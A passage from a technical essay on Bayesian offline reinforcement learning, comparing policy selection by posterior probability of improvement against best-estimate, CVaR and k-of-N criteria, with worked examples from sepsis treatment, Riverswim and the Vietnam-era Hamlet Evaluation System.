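The theory in the same paper requires the number of models, K, to grow in proportion to the number of recorded episodes, T. Monte Carlo error adds a loss of order 1/√K per episode, or T/√K over T episodes. If K grows in proportion to T, this total grows only as √T, no faster than the loss from limited data. The argument doesn't determine the constant of proportionality, so we can't use it to decide whether 10,000 episodes need 100 models or 100,000.

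Song and colleagues also approximate posterior quantiles by sampling. They treat the computation as negligible compared with acting in the real environment, assume that the approximation can be made as close as desired, and leave its error out of their analysis. This is reasonable in theory if users of the method draw enough models to make the assumption true.

Badings and colleagues drew far more models, between 1,000 and 25,000 for each benchmark problem. They drew 5,000 for the drone example, which has about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters. The requirement was a 90% chance of reaching the target safely. When every wind condition was equally likely, they had 99.99% confidence that the drone would meet the requirement on at least 90.6% of days. Lowering the confidence to 90% raised that figure only to 91.1%. The drone may follow a different flight plan for each day's wind, whereas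 a policy comparison keeps both policies fixed, but the sampled models are counted the same way.

The number of models needed does not depend on how many states each one has. Each MDP counts as one win or one failure, whatever its size, so the binomial distribution of the total depends only on p and K. The time to solve each model does grow with the number of states. Badings and colleagues solved 1,000 models in less than half a second on a benchmark with 272 states, and in about two and a half minutes on one with 865,592.

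In a problem the size of the Michigan study's, computing both values in 10,000 models takes about 3 billion arithmetic operations, which a computer can do in seconds, so there is little reason to stop at 250 or 500 models. Sequential stopping is more useful when each model requires a lot of computation, particularly when every value requires many rollouts.

### Many tests on the same draws

An analyst can value several candidates in the same sampled models, but the chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong rises with the number of candidates. A simple correction divides the accepted risk among them, as Wilson does when he checks several settings at once. With C candidates, this changes ln(2/η) to ln(2C/η) in Hoeffding's formula. Keeping the error below 0.05 for all of fifty candidates requires 1,521 models, only about twice the 738 needed for one, because the number of candidates enters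 through a logarithm.

This correction also limits the bias from picking the candidate with the highest estimate. Suppose fifty candidates each have a true probability of 0.90 of beating the baseline, and the analyst estimates each probability from 250 sampled models. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.019. If the errors were independent, the highest of the fifty estimates would average about 0.94. Evaluating every candidate on the same sampled models correlates the errors, which usually reduces the bias but does not remove it.

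Testing the chosen candidate on fresh draws removes the selection bias from the estimate. Drawing more models takes only computing time, so the analyst doesn't have to hold back half of the original set. The fresh test covers a single policy, so it also needs no correction for the forty-nine discarded candidates.

Splitting the draws protects less when a method builds a policy step by step. Sonabend-W and colleagues work backwards from the last time step and use the same half of the draws for every test. When they test an action at an early step, the policy for later steps already depends on test results from that half. Testing the finished policy on fresh draws would avoid this dependence too.

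### Draws that are not independent

All the formulas above assume independent draws. We can sample these directly from a Dirichlet posterior. More complicated posteriors, such as those from many hierarchical priors, often require Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces each draw by modifying the previous one. Neighbouring draws are then similar, so a run of wins may provide little more information than a single win.

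If the correlation between the records of successive draws is ρ, and it falls to ρ², ρ³ and so on at greater distances, K draws are worth about

K(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, a chain of 10,000 is worth only about 526. The analyst should estimate ρ from the wins and failures themselves, because they can be more or less correlated than the model's parameters. Putting this effective number into the standard error gives a reasonable approximation. It does not make a Clopper-Pearson interval exact, and no formula of this kind can reveal that a chain has missed part of the posterior altogether.

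Comparing every candidate value with every baseline value would reduce the number of sampled models needed if the two values were independent. A thousand values of each policy would give a million pairs instead of a thousand, but the gain in precision would be much smaller than the increase in pairs. With two normal distributions of equal spread and p = 0.95, using all pairs would cut the variance of the estimate by about 60%.

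In a policy comparison, however, the two values are usually dependent, and 999,000 of the million pairs would combine values from different models. Using all the pairs would give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability, the one for policies evaluated on separately drawn models.

### What more draws cannot do

Sampling more models adds no evidence about the environment. In the two-step example at m = 0.05, 10,000 models give an estimated probability of 0.98, with a standard error of about 0.001. If one of action b's 18 successes in 20 tries had been a failure, the probability would be about 0.94, and a decision-maker with a 95% threshold would keep the baseline. One more or one fewer success in the records changes the probability by far more than the Monte Carlo error. Only more tries of action b could show whether its success rate is really as high as those 20 suggest.

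## The case for deciding by the probability of improvement

The main argument for deciding by the probability of improvement is that its threshold corresponds to a risk people can discuss. A hospital committee that sets the threshold at 95% accepts a 5% chance, given the data and the prior, that the new policy fails to beat the baseline by the required margin. Sonabend-W and colleagues contrast this with methods that pull a new policy towards the recorded behaviour. Those methods need a parameter for the strength of the pull, and its value can't be read directly as a risk.

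A low probability is also useful to the committee. Behzadian and colleagues make this point about the percentile criterion, which gives a value that the policy will reach with high probability. If that value is too low, the decision-maker can collect more data or try another approach instead of being unpleasantly surprised after deployment.

The probability depends on both the size of the estimated gain and the amount of data behind it. Suppose the usual treatment succeeded in 600 of 1,000 cases, and an analyst considers four alternatives, with a uniform prior for every success rate:

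| Record of the alternative | Observed lead | Probability that it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 15 points | 0.34 |
| 75 of 100 | 15 points | below 0.01 |
| 63 of 100 | 3 points | 0.29 |
| 630 of 1,000 | 3 points | 0.08 |

All four treatments look better than the usual one on a best estimate. A decision-maker who tolerates a 5% risk of a worse treatment would adopt only the one with 75 successes in 100. Someone who tolerates 10% would also adopt the one with 630 in 1,000.

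The probability also accounts for the dependence between the two policies' values, which separate intervals leave out. In the two-step example, the probability that the candidate is better is 0.996, but a reader comparing only the 95% intervals might doubt which policy is better because the intervals overlap slightly. They run from roughly 0.38 to 0.56 for the baseline's value and from 0.55 to 0.82 for the candidate's.

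### Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning

Sonabend-W and colleagues apply the idea to individual decisions within a policy. Their method, Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning (ESRL), builds a new policy by checking, for each state and time step, whether the data justify departing from what clinicians usually do.

They explain the reasoning with two medical examples. If most doctors follow a good guideline, the records contain few cases of any other treatment, so the values of the alternatives are very uncertain. The method then stays with the guideline unless an alternative looks much better. If doctors disagree, the records cover several treatments well, and the method can depart from the majority's choice for a smaller apparent gain.

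For each decision, the null hypothesis is that the proposed action is no better than the clinicians' action. The null probability is the posterior probability that this is true. The method works backwards in time:

1. Draw K models from the posterior and split them into two halves. For each state and time step, find the clinicians' most common action in the records.
2. Start at the last time step. In each sampled model, compute the value of every action in every state.
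3. Let each model in one half vote for its best action, and propose the action with the most votes.
4. In the other half, count the share of models in which the proposed action is worth less than the clinicians' action. This share estimates the null probability.
5. If the share is below a chosen level α, adopt the proposed action. Otherwise, keep the clinicians' action.
6. Move back one time step and repeat, valuing each action on the assumption that later treatment follows the decisions already made.

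With a margin of zero and no ties, a null probability below α is the same as a probability of improvement above 1 − α. Keeping the clinicians' action does not imply that it is better, because the data may just be too limited to support a change.

When a test succeeds, the published algorithm keeps each sampled model's preferred action, even if a different action won the vote. It then takes the whole final policy from a model whose policy matches the majority in every state or, if there is none, from the model whose policy matches most often. In the second case, the final policy can include actions that no test covered. Using the winning action in each state would avoid this.

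### Results in a simulated river

Riverswim is a standard test problem with six states in a row, like positions along a river. At each of 20 time steps, the swimmer goes left or right. Swimming left always works, and at the left end it gives a reward of 0.005. Swimming right can fail, but at the right end it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The best policy has an average total reward of 2 per episode.

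Sonabend-W and colleagues trained a policy through 10,000 episodes of direct practice. They used it to generate datasets that varied in the number of episodes and in the share of the policy's actions replaced with random ones. From each dataset they trained policies with ESRL at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, with four neural-network methods that learn the values of actions, and with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. They tested each policy for 10,000 episodes and repeated the whole process 50 times.

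With 200 recorded episodes, ESRL and behaviour cloning performed well across the different shares of random actions, while the neural-network methods had too little data to learn a good policy. When only 5% of the actions were random, the neural networks generally failed because the records contained little exploration.

These results support the claim that ESRL avoids harmful changes. They are weaker evidence that it finds improvements, because the recorded policy was already good and keeping its usual action was generally right. Behaviour cloning did well for the same reason, without sampling any models. Sonabend-W and colleagues point out that it would do worse if the recorded policy were poor.

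In the third state from the left, early in the episode, swimming left had the higher average value across 250 sampled models, so the best-estimate rule would have chosen it. The test instead kept the recorded action, swimming right, which was optimal, because the values of the two actions were very uncertain.

In explaining these results, the paper mistakenly says that high variance in the posteriors leads ESRL to "reject the null more often and favor the behavior policy." Under ESRL's rule, rejecting the null means departing from the behaviour policy. When an action looks better on average, a wider posterior usually raises the null probability, so ESRL rejects the null less often. The introduction also states the null backwards, as the hypothesis that the alternative is better. The formal definition and the algorithm agree with the steps above, except in how they treat exact ties.

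Sonabend-W and colleagues also tested how accurately sampled models predict a policy's value. They compared the sampled models with models built directly from observed counts and with importance sampling, which reweights the recorded episodes by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. On small datasets, the average over sampled models had a substantially lower squared error. With more data, the average converged to the estimates from counts. The comparison supports using sampled models to estimate a policy's value, but it doesn't test whether a reported 95% probability of improvement is right 95% of the time.

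### Results from sepsis records

The medical application was sepsis treatment, using 12,991 episodes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sonabend-W and colleagues grouped 46 measurements of each patient's condition into 1,000 clusters, which they used as states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five dose levels of fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors. An episode had ten four-hour steps, with a reward at each step for a low score on a scale of organ failure.

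The training data was 80% of the episodes, about 104,000 steps spread over 25,000 state-action pairs, or roughly four steps per pair on average. With so little data on most alternatives to the physicians' actions, ESRL hardly departed from them.

Two hand-picked states illustrate the result. The first was rare in the records, and the posterior values of the physicians' action and the proposed action were nearly the same, so ESRL kept the physicians' action. Sonabend-W and colleagues suggest that in such a case a doctor could choose the treatment with the fewest side effects. The second state was common and had narrower posteriors, so ESRL departed from the physicians' action at all three levels of α.

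Using 500 sampled models rather than outcomes in patients, they estimated higher values for the whole policies learned by ESRL and one neural-network method, random ensemble mixture (REM), than for the other learned policies. They conclude that the data do not support a policy better than the physicians' and that less cautious methods could do substantially worse. They used the same modelling approach to select the ESRL policy and to value it, so an error in the states or the prior could favour ESRL in the comparison.

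The method's theoretical guarantee says little at this scale. It bounds the total loss over T episodes by a constant times

τS√(AT log(SAT)),

where τ is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With τ = 10, S = 1,000, A = 25 and T = 10,393, the expression is about 22 million, before the unspecified constant. Since each reward is between 0 and 1, the total loss can never exceed 104,000. The bound also measures loss against an idealised ESRL policy, which itself falls back on the clinicians' action when its null probability is too high. A small loss would therefore not show that the policy had beaten the clinicians.

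### Testing each state or the whole policy

A policy can fail a test as a whole even if its change in every state passes. Suppose there are eleven equally common types of patient, each needing one decision, with independent posteriors. For each type, the new treatment gains 1 with probability 0.96 and loses 20 with probability 0.04, so every change passes at α = 0.05. But a single loss outweighs ten gains, so the policy that makes all eleven changes has a 36% chance of being worse than the baseline on average.

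Testing each state separately can also be too strict. Suppose that for each of the eleven types, the new treatment gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. No type passes at α = 0.05, so ESRL would keep the clinicians' action for all of them. But the policy that changes all eleven decisions is worse than the clinicians' policy only if at least six of the changes lose, which has a probability of about 0.0003. A hospital that must adopt or reject an entire policy should test that policy as a whole.

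Sonabend-W and colleagues offer a test for two complete policies, but their formula calculates the probability of winning from each starting state and then averages those probabilities. The earlier example of severe and mild cases showed that this can undervalue a policy that is certainly better on average. It can also favour one that is certainly worse. Suppose that in every sampled model the candidate's value is 1 higher than the baseline's for 96% of patients and 50 lower for the other 4%. The formula gives 0.96, which exceeds a 95% threshold. But the average change is 0.96 − 2 = −1.04 in every model, so the probability that the candidate has the higher average value is zero.

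Their null hypothesis, as written, instead compares the policies' values after averaging each over starting states and the posterior. This comparison is the best-estimate rule, and it leaves no probability to estimate because both averages are fixed once the data are given.

### Limiting harm to subgroups

Averaging the result for each group is appropriate if the aim is to limit how many groups a new policy harms. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) develops a criterion for this purpose. The paper studies problems with one decision per person or region, based on recorded characteristics such as age or location. Those with the same characteristics form a group.

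Their example has two groups of equal size and a baseline worth 0 to both. One new policy gains 4 for group A and loses 2 for group B, while another gains 1 for each. Both policies raise the average by 1, but the first harms half the population.

For a policy π, a baseline b and a model M, let R(π, b, M) be the share of the population in groups that π makes worse off. Jia and colleagues call this the Average Conditional Risk. They choose the policy π that will

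maximise E[V(π, M) | D], subject to E[R(π, b, M) | D] ≤ L,

where L is the largest expected share that the decision-maker will accept. With L = 0.05, a randomly chosen group has at most a 5% posterior probability of being worse off.

This criterion behaves differently from the policy-level probability as data accumulate. If the analyst learns the true model almost exactly, the probability that the first policy in the example is better on average approaches 1. The policy still harms half the population, because more data reduce uncertainty about its effects without making them equal across groups.

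The constraint is also easier to compute than it first appears. The expected share of harmed groups equals the average, over the population, of each group's posterior probability of harm. For every group and possible decision, the analyst can therefore use the sampled models to compute two numbers in advance:

- the average gain over the baseline;
- the share of models in which the decision makes the group worse off.

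The remaining task is to choose decisions with the largest total gain while keeping the population-weighted total of the risks below L. Jia and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the original one. A constraint on the whole policy's probability of improvement does not split into a sum over groups, because the analyst has to add the groups' gains and losses within each model before checking whether the policy beats the baseline.

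Another of their examples shows how the constraint changes a decision. The baseline treats nobody. Treatment has an estimated effect of 10 with variance 100 in one group, and 1 with variance 0.1 in the other. If both posteriors are normal, the probabilities of harm are about 0.16 and 0.0008. If the groups are the same size, treating both gives an expected harmed share of 0.08, so with L = 0.05 the policy treats only the group with the smaller, more certain effect. This gives up most of the expected gain. Supporters of the best estimate object that the constraint ignores the size of gains and losses.

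Even a strict limit does not protect every group. If L = 0.05, a group that makes up 5% of the population could be certain to lose if nobody else faces any risk. The result also depends on which characteristics define the groups, since a group that gains on average can contain people who lose. Because the data never include the same person's outcomes under two decisions, Jia and colleagues do not try to control the share of individuals harmed.

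They tested their method in simulations with 50 to 500 observations. Treatment helped people with positive values of two characteristics and harmed everyone else. A tighter limit reduced the share of the population that the learned policy harmed. A limit of around 0.05 also produced a higher average value than maximising the estimated value with no limit, especially with small samples or noisy outcomes. In those cases, the limit kept the method from acting on apparent gains that were mostly noise.

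### Security scores in the Vietnam War

Jia and colleagues applied the criterion to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States military used during the Vietnam War to rate the security of regions. The system combined 169 indicators into 20 scores, then used a hierarchy of decision tables to combine those into one security score from 1 to 5. Air Force commanders used this score when choosing targets, and regions with low scores had the highest priority.

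Dell and Querubin had earlier compared regions just above and just below the cut-offs between scores and found that air strikes were largely counterproductive, increasing insurgent activity and reducing civic engagement. Jia and colleagues asked whether data available at the time could have produced a better scoring system. Their data covered 1,954 regions, of which commanders targeted 1,024 in the last quarter of 1969, and included measures of regional safety, the economy and civic society from January 1970.

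The existing system always gave the same score to regions with the same inputs, so the records contain no outcomes for such regions under a different score. Jia and colleagues estimated these missing outcomes from those in similar regions, using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. The estimates depend on the assumed smoothness, which is one example of sensitivity to the prior.

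They kept the hierarchy and changed only the tables, requiring that a better input never lead to a lower security score. When they relaxed the limit on expected harm, the method changed more entries in the final table and the estimated benefit rose. With a limit of 0.1, the learned final table generally rated regions as more secure than the original did. When the aim was regional safety or a better economy, it gave less weight to military scores and more to social and economic ones.

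These changes are in the same direction as Dell and Querubin's finding, since higher scores would probably have meant fewer air strikes. The agreement is only partly independent support, because both studies used the same outcome measures. Nobody observed the regions under the new tables. The analysis also assumes that one region's score did not affect outcomes in another, which is doubtful in a war where fighters could move between regions.

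### Checking a policy and searching for one

Testing one candidate against a baseline is easy because the analyst only has to evaluate two policies in each sampled model. Finding the policy with the best percentile is much harder. The Michigan problem, with 60 states and two actions, has 2⁶⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁸) policies that choose one fixed action per state. A computer that evaluated a billion policies a second would need 36 years to go through them all in a single model.

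In a known MDP, dynamic programming avoids this enumeration by working out the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. This fails for percentiles because the best action in one state can depend on which models give low returns for the actions chosen in other states.

A small example shows the problem. A policy visits two states, one after the other, and its rewards add up. In each state it can take a cautious or a bold action, and three models are equally likely:

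| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, in either state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bold, in the first state | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bold, in the second state | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The decision-maker wants the highest total that the policy will reach in at least two of the three models. By this measure, taking the cautious action twice scores 2, and so does taking the bold action twice, which gives totals of 2, 2 and 4. Taking the bold action just once scores 3. The best action in the second state therefore depends on the action taken in the first, even though the first action has no effect on what happens later.

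Delage and Mannor showed that optimising the percentile is NP-hard when uncertainty about the model takes a general form, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the problem remains NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known, if the distribution of the unknown rewards is unrestricted.

*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) attributes the difficulty mainly to the number of possible combinations of actions. Maximising the average value over several models, which involves no percentile, is also NP-hard, a result the paper credits to Steimle and colleagues. Ordinary dynamic programming does not solve that problem either, because a policy's average value over several models generally differs from its value in one averaged model.

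Delage and Mannor approximated the percentile with a simpler function of the policy. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues restate their result that the resulting loss is of order 1/√(δN), where δ is the accepted risk and N is the number of records for the least-observed state-action pair. This bound is of little help with the sepsis data, which average four records per pair, because some pairs almost certainly have no records and the bound would then be infinite.

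Behzadian and colleagues instead optimise the worst case over a set of models that holds most of the posterior probability. This can be much more cautious than optimising the percentile itself. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an action has three possible rewards, 0.25, 0.25 and −1, with a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior for their probabilities. The exact 20th percentile of the action's value is about 0.15. Under the worst model in a standard set built for the same 80% confidence, the value is only 0.025.

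Another option is to replace the percentile with a convex risk measure, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome over a specified worst fraction of cases. Lin and Zhou (2025) developed an efficient approximate algorithm for a Bayesian problem of this kind. The algorithm computes a policy that does well by the chosen risk measure, but that policy may not have the best percentile or the highest probability of improvement.

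### Screening a short list

A simpler way to avoid the search is to let existing algorithms propose a few policies and then compare those. *An Offline Risk-aware Policy Selection Method for Bayesian Markov Decision Processes* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2021) presents a version called Exploitation vs Caution, which selects from a fixed set of candidates the policy that scores best on a risk-aware objective over the posterior. In the published code of the same name, the user chooses the quantile and the confidence level.

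The method is designed for offline problems in which robustness matters more than computing time. It reportedly selected robust policies in tests on several simple environments with discrete states. Those tests do not establish how well it would work with large clinical records. The work appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, according to *Selecting the best RL result from offline RL*.

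Other researchers also separate proposing policies from choosing among them. Yang and colleagues estimate distributions of policy values and use them to choose among given policies by whatever measure the user prefers. Fellows and colleagues use a posterior over models to choose a learning algorithm's settings from recorded data alone. They criticise existing offline methods for relying on undocumented trials in the real environment to tune these settings, which would defeat the purpose of learning offline when such trials are unsafe.

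When deciding whether to replace a baseline, the analyst should rank candidates by their gain over it in each sampled model. Ranking them by a quantile of their own values would ignore how those values vary with the baseline's across models. One reasonable rule is to choose the candidate with the highest average gain among those whose probability of improvement reaches the threshold, and to keep the baseline if none qualifies. This is the constrained problem of Laroche and colleagues, restricted to a list of candidates short enough to check in full.

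Valuing twenty candidates and the baseline takes only about ten times as much computation as valuing one candidate and the baseline. The candidates may come from the same dataset as the posterior, because the policies are fixed once the data are known and the posterior takes account of the data. Choosing the apparent winner from a finite number of draws still favours candidates whose estimates are high by chance, so estimating its probability of improvement requires a fresh set of draws.

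Screening can only find the best policy on the list. If every algorithm proposes a policy that relies on poorly recorded actions, all the policies may fail the threshold even though a more modest change would pass. The analyst can reduce this risk by adding candidates that follow the baseline except in a few well-recorded states. The Michigan policy, for example, differed from the clinicians' usual practice in only two of 60 states.

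## The case for deciding by the best estimate

Under the best-estimate rule, a decision-maker switches to the new policy whenever its estimated value is higher than the baseline's, even if it loses in many of the sampled models. There are two ways to calculate that estimate, and they can lead to opposite decisions.

### One model, or the average over many

An analyst can value both policies in a single model, either the maximum-likelihood model or the posterior-mean model, which gives each transition its average probability over the posterior. Alternatively, the analyst can value both policies in many sampled models and average the results. For the candidate c, the posterior-mean model gives V(c, E[M | D]), while averaging over the sampled models gives E[V(c, M) | D].

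Suppose a new machine earns 1 every day until it breaks down. The chance p that it survives from one day to the next is either 0.80 or 0.96, with equal probability. Its expected total earnings are 1/(1 − p), which is 5 in one model and 25 in the other, an average of 15. The posterior-mean model has p = 0.88, which gives only 8.3. If the present machine is certain to earn 10, you would keep it if you used the posterior-mean model and replace it if you used the average.

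The results differ because value is not a linear function of the probabilities. The machine earns something on the third day only if it survives twice, which has probability p². The average of p² over the two models is 0.781, but the square of the average p is 0.774, and the relative gap widens on later days. The posterior-mean model in effect describes a machine whose quality changes at random every day, but the real machine is either good or bad for its whole life.

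The two calculations agree if the uncertain probabilities are independent and no episode uses the same one twice. This is true of the two-step example, where both give an average gain of 0.21. More data also brings the two results closer. With a Beta(27, 3) posterior for p, the machine's value is 10 under the posterior-mean model and 14.5 when averaged over the posterior. With ten times the counts, Beta(270, 30), the figures are 10 and 10.3.

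Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, compared the two approaches in a small invented model of diabetes care. It had nine states, each combining blood glucose with meal size, and three insulin decisions a day. Patients varied in their sensitivity to insulin, so the transition probabilities depended on one another. They tested several policies in more than 10,000 sampled models. The best policy for the mean model did poorly, and a policy optimised for the average value was better at almost every percentile. Part of its advantage may have come from memory, because their method lets a policy use a patient's earlier states, which contain clues about their sensitivity.

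Searching for a policy in a single model is also dangerous because the algorithm can exploit the model's errors, choosing actions whose rewards the model overestimates, especially actions that the data do not cover (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022, *One Risk to Rule Them All*). The posterior average is therefore the stronger version of the best-estimate rule.

### The argument from expected utility

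In expected utility theory, a rational decision-maker assigns a utility to each outcome and chooses the option with the highest average utility. If value measures everything that the decision-maker cares about, they should switch whenever the average gain,

E[V(c, M) − V(b, M) | D],

is positive. The probability of improvement is then beside the point, because the average already weights every gain and loss by its probability.

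The probability of improvement ignores the size of a loss. Suppose a candidate has a 96% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 4% chance of losing 10. It passes a 95% test with a margin of zero, but its average gain is

0.96 × 0.1 − 0.04 × 10 = −0.304.

A hospital network that made 100 independent switches of this kind would gain overall only if none failed, since one loss of 10 outweighs 99 gains of 0.1. The chance of no failures is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, so the network would almost certainly lose overall even though each switch would probably succeed.

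Choosing a stricter threshold does not solve the problem in general. Let p be the probability that the candidate wins, G its average gain in the models where it wins, and L its average loss in the others. The average gain is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L/(G + L).

A 95% threshold matches this condition only if L is 19 times G. The break-even probability is 50% when gains and losses are the same size, and about 99% in the example, where L is 100 times G.

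The test can also block a very good switch. A candidate with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 0.1 fails a 95% threshold, although its average gain is 8.99.

Deciding by the average can look reckless when data are scarce. In the earlier comparison of four alternative treatments, an analyst who did so would choose even the one with 3 successes in 4 over the usual treatment, because its average success rate under the uniform prior is 4/6, or 67%, against 60%. A supporter of the average can reply that the prior is at fault. If the analyst expects new treatments to succeed about half the time, and gives this belief the weight of 20 imaginary cases, the average falls to 13/24, or 54%, and the analyst keeps the usual treatment.

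The average improvement is also easier to estimate correctly than the probability of improvement. Valuing the two policies in separately drawn models adds noise to the average but no bias, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. Using separate draws to estimate the probability of improvement gives a wrong answer.

### The same dispute in health economics

In health economics, the dispute goes back at least to Claxton's *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), which takes a decision-making approach to evaluating health care technologies. Health economists often compare treatments by net monetary benefit, which converts health gains into money at a chosen rate and subtracts the costs. They draw many sets of values for the uncertain parameters and calculate each treatment's net benefit under each set.

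A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve shows the share of draws in which a treatment is the best choice, for a range of conversion rates. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (2006) interprets this share as the Bayesian probability that the treatment is cost-effective, given the data. This probability is the same kind of number as the probability of improvement.

The treatment that wins most often may not have the highest average net benefit. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* (2022) therefore presents the curve with a frontier that marks the treatment with the highest average, and adds expected loss curves. A treatment's expected loss is the average amount by which it falls short of the best choice in each draw. In the 96% example, the expected loss is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 for switching and 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096 for staying. The difference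 is the same 0.304 as before. The smaller figure, 0.096, is also the most that learning the true model before deciding would be worth.

Bodies such as NICE, which evaluates treatments in the United Kingdom, use economic models that base decisions on the average. According to *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial* (2025), adoption under such a model depends on whether the new treatment has the larger net benefit, regardless of statistical significance.

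*Decision curve analysis* (2023) defends the same position for medical prediction models. Demonstrating a statistically significant gain in net benefit would often take samples in the millions, and patients would do worse while they waited for useful models. In the paper's example, a statistician choosing between two bus routes should take the one that looks better and perhaps record more travel times for the next trip. On this view, people should act on the central estimate now and use the uncertainty to help decide what to study next.

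### A single deployment and irreversible losses

A bus passenger who picks a bad route can change it the next day, but a hospital that adopts the wrong treatment policy repeats the mistake with every patient. The hospital may also never face enough similar decisions for the good and bad ones to even out.

Expected utility theory applies to single choices too, so its defenders need not treat this as an objection. They can say that if a loss of 10 is more than ten times as bad as a loss of 1, the utilities should reflect that. But then the average value is the wrong quantity to maximise, and somebody has to specify how much worse the larger loss is.

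Song and colleagues construct a case in which the average favours an action that is disastrous in a minority of plausible models. The following numbers satisfy their conditions. A safe action pays 0.3 at every step. A risky action pays nothing at first and then leads permanently to one of two states. With posterior probability 0.9, it is a state that pays 1 per step, and otherwise it is one that costs 5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe action is worth 3, while the risky one is worth 9 in the good model and −45 in the bad one. The risky action's average value is

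0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 45 = 3.6,

so the best-estimate rule chooses it. Compared with the safe action, it gains 6 in the good model and loses 48 in the bad one. The uncertain transition happens only once, so the posterior-mean model and the posterior average agree, and the example is a challenge to both.

A 95% test would keep the safe action here. But if the good model had a probability of 0.96, the risky action would pass the test, with the same loss of 48 in the other 4% of cases. The example therefore gives only limited support for using the probability of improvement.

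Song and colleagues call choosing the risky action a failure mode of planning with the posterior mean. Someone who accepts the values as utilities would disagree, because the average already includes the full loss of 48. The choice is a mistake only if the bad state is worse than a penalty of 5 per step, or if the decision-maker has a reason to give large losses extra weight.

Irreversibility can justify delay even for someone who cares only about averages. Suppose a new policy would run for ten years. It gains 1 a year with probability 0.6 and loses 1 a year with probability 0.4, and a trial elsewhere will show which within a year. Ignoring discounting, the average gains are:

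| | Switch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The switch is reversible | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
| The switch is permanent | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |

The best choice depends on whether the hospital can go back, although the probability of improvement is 0.6 in both rows.

Economists call the benefit of waiting for information an option value. But *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation* (2020) points out that delay can also do permanent damage, because greenhouse gases accumulate while investors wait. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* (2017) summarises a model by McCardle in which the best policy is to adopt a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it if the benefit is below a lower one, and pay for more information in between.

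*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (2024) describes a similar option for health agencies, which is to withhold a decision until more data arrive. This may be the only option when adoption would be hard to reverse, but patients may miss a better treatment in the meantime. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to consider collecting more data, but it does not imply a fixed threshold such as 95%.

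Waiting helps only if it brings useful information. In another example from Song and colleagues, an exploratory action would reveal which of two models is true, while the safe action reveals nothing. A rule based only on the bad model selects the safe action every time, because no new information arrives to change the choice. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 0.5 per step from the safe action, always taking that action is worth 5, but exploring would be worth 8.1 if the good model were true. A hospital has the same problem if it waits for more records produced by the baseline, because those records contain no data on actions that the baseline never takes.

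### Conditional value at risk

A decision-maker who wants to give extra weight to models in which the new policy does badly can use a measure that still counts the size of each loss, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR). To compare two policies, the analyst sorts the K differences in value and averages the lowest 5%, or 50 of them if K is 1,000.

In the 96% example, the worst 5% of models are the 4% that lose 10 and another 1% that gain 0.1, so the CVaR is (−0.4 + 0.001)/0.05 = −7.98. The fifth percentile is a gain of 0.1 however large the losses are, because only 4% of models lose. In the two-step example, the candidate still gains roughly 0.05 on average in its worst 5% of models.

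This kind of caution has less effect as data accumulates. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) applies CVaR to the posterior at every step of the value calculation. It shows that, with enough data, the result lies below the true value on average by an amount proportional to 1/√N for N recorded transitions, so four times as much data halves the shortfall. The shortfall disappears if the analyst widens the worst fraction to include every model, because CVaR is then the ordinary mean.

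Rigter and colleagues instead apply CVaR to transitions in the posterior-mean model, where uncertainty about the model and randomness within it both widen the spread of outcomes. In their single-decision example, ordinary planning picks an action outside the range of the data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 has the highest average reward, but −0.35 does better on the worst 10% of outcomes because its rewards vary less.

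They intend this to protect against bad luck as well as bad models. But for a hospital with thousands of patients, it would penalise a treatment for variation between patients that largely averages out. Applying CVaR to the K differences avoids this.

### The k-of-N measure

Chen and Bowling's k-of-N measure gives extra weight to bad models through the way it samples them. For a single policy, it works as follows.

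1. Draw N models from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy's value in each.
3. Rank the models from the lowest value to the highest.
4. Pick one of the k lowest at random and record its value.
5. Repeat with fresh sets of N models and average the recorded values.

To compare a candidate with a baseline, the analyst can rank the models by the difference in value instead.

The 1-of-1 measure is the posterior average. With k = 1, increasing N puts more weight on bad models. When N is large, the k-of-N measure is close to CVaR over the worst k/N of models. Measures with the same ratio can still weight models differently. For example, 1-of-5 puts 67% of its weight on the worst fifth of models, while 10-of-50 puts 89% there. In the diabetes test, the 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth but lost more value in the others.

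The table applies the measures to the three candidates discussed above.

| Candidate's gain or loss | Probability of a gain | Average gain | CVaR, worst 5% | 1-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
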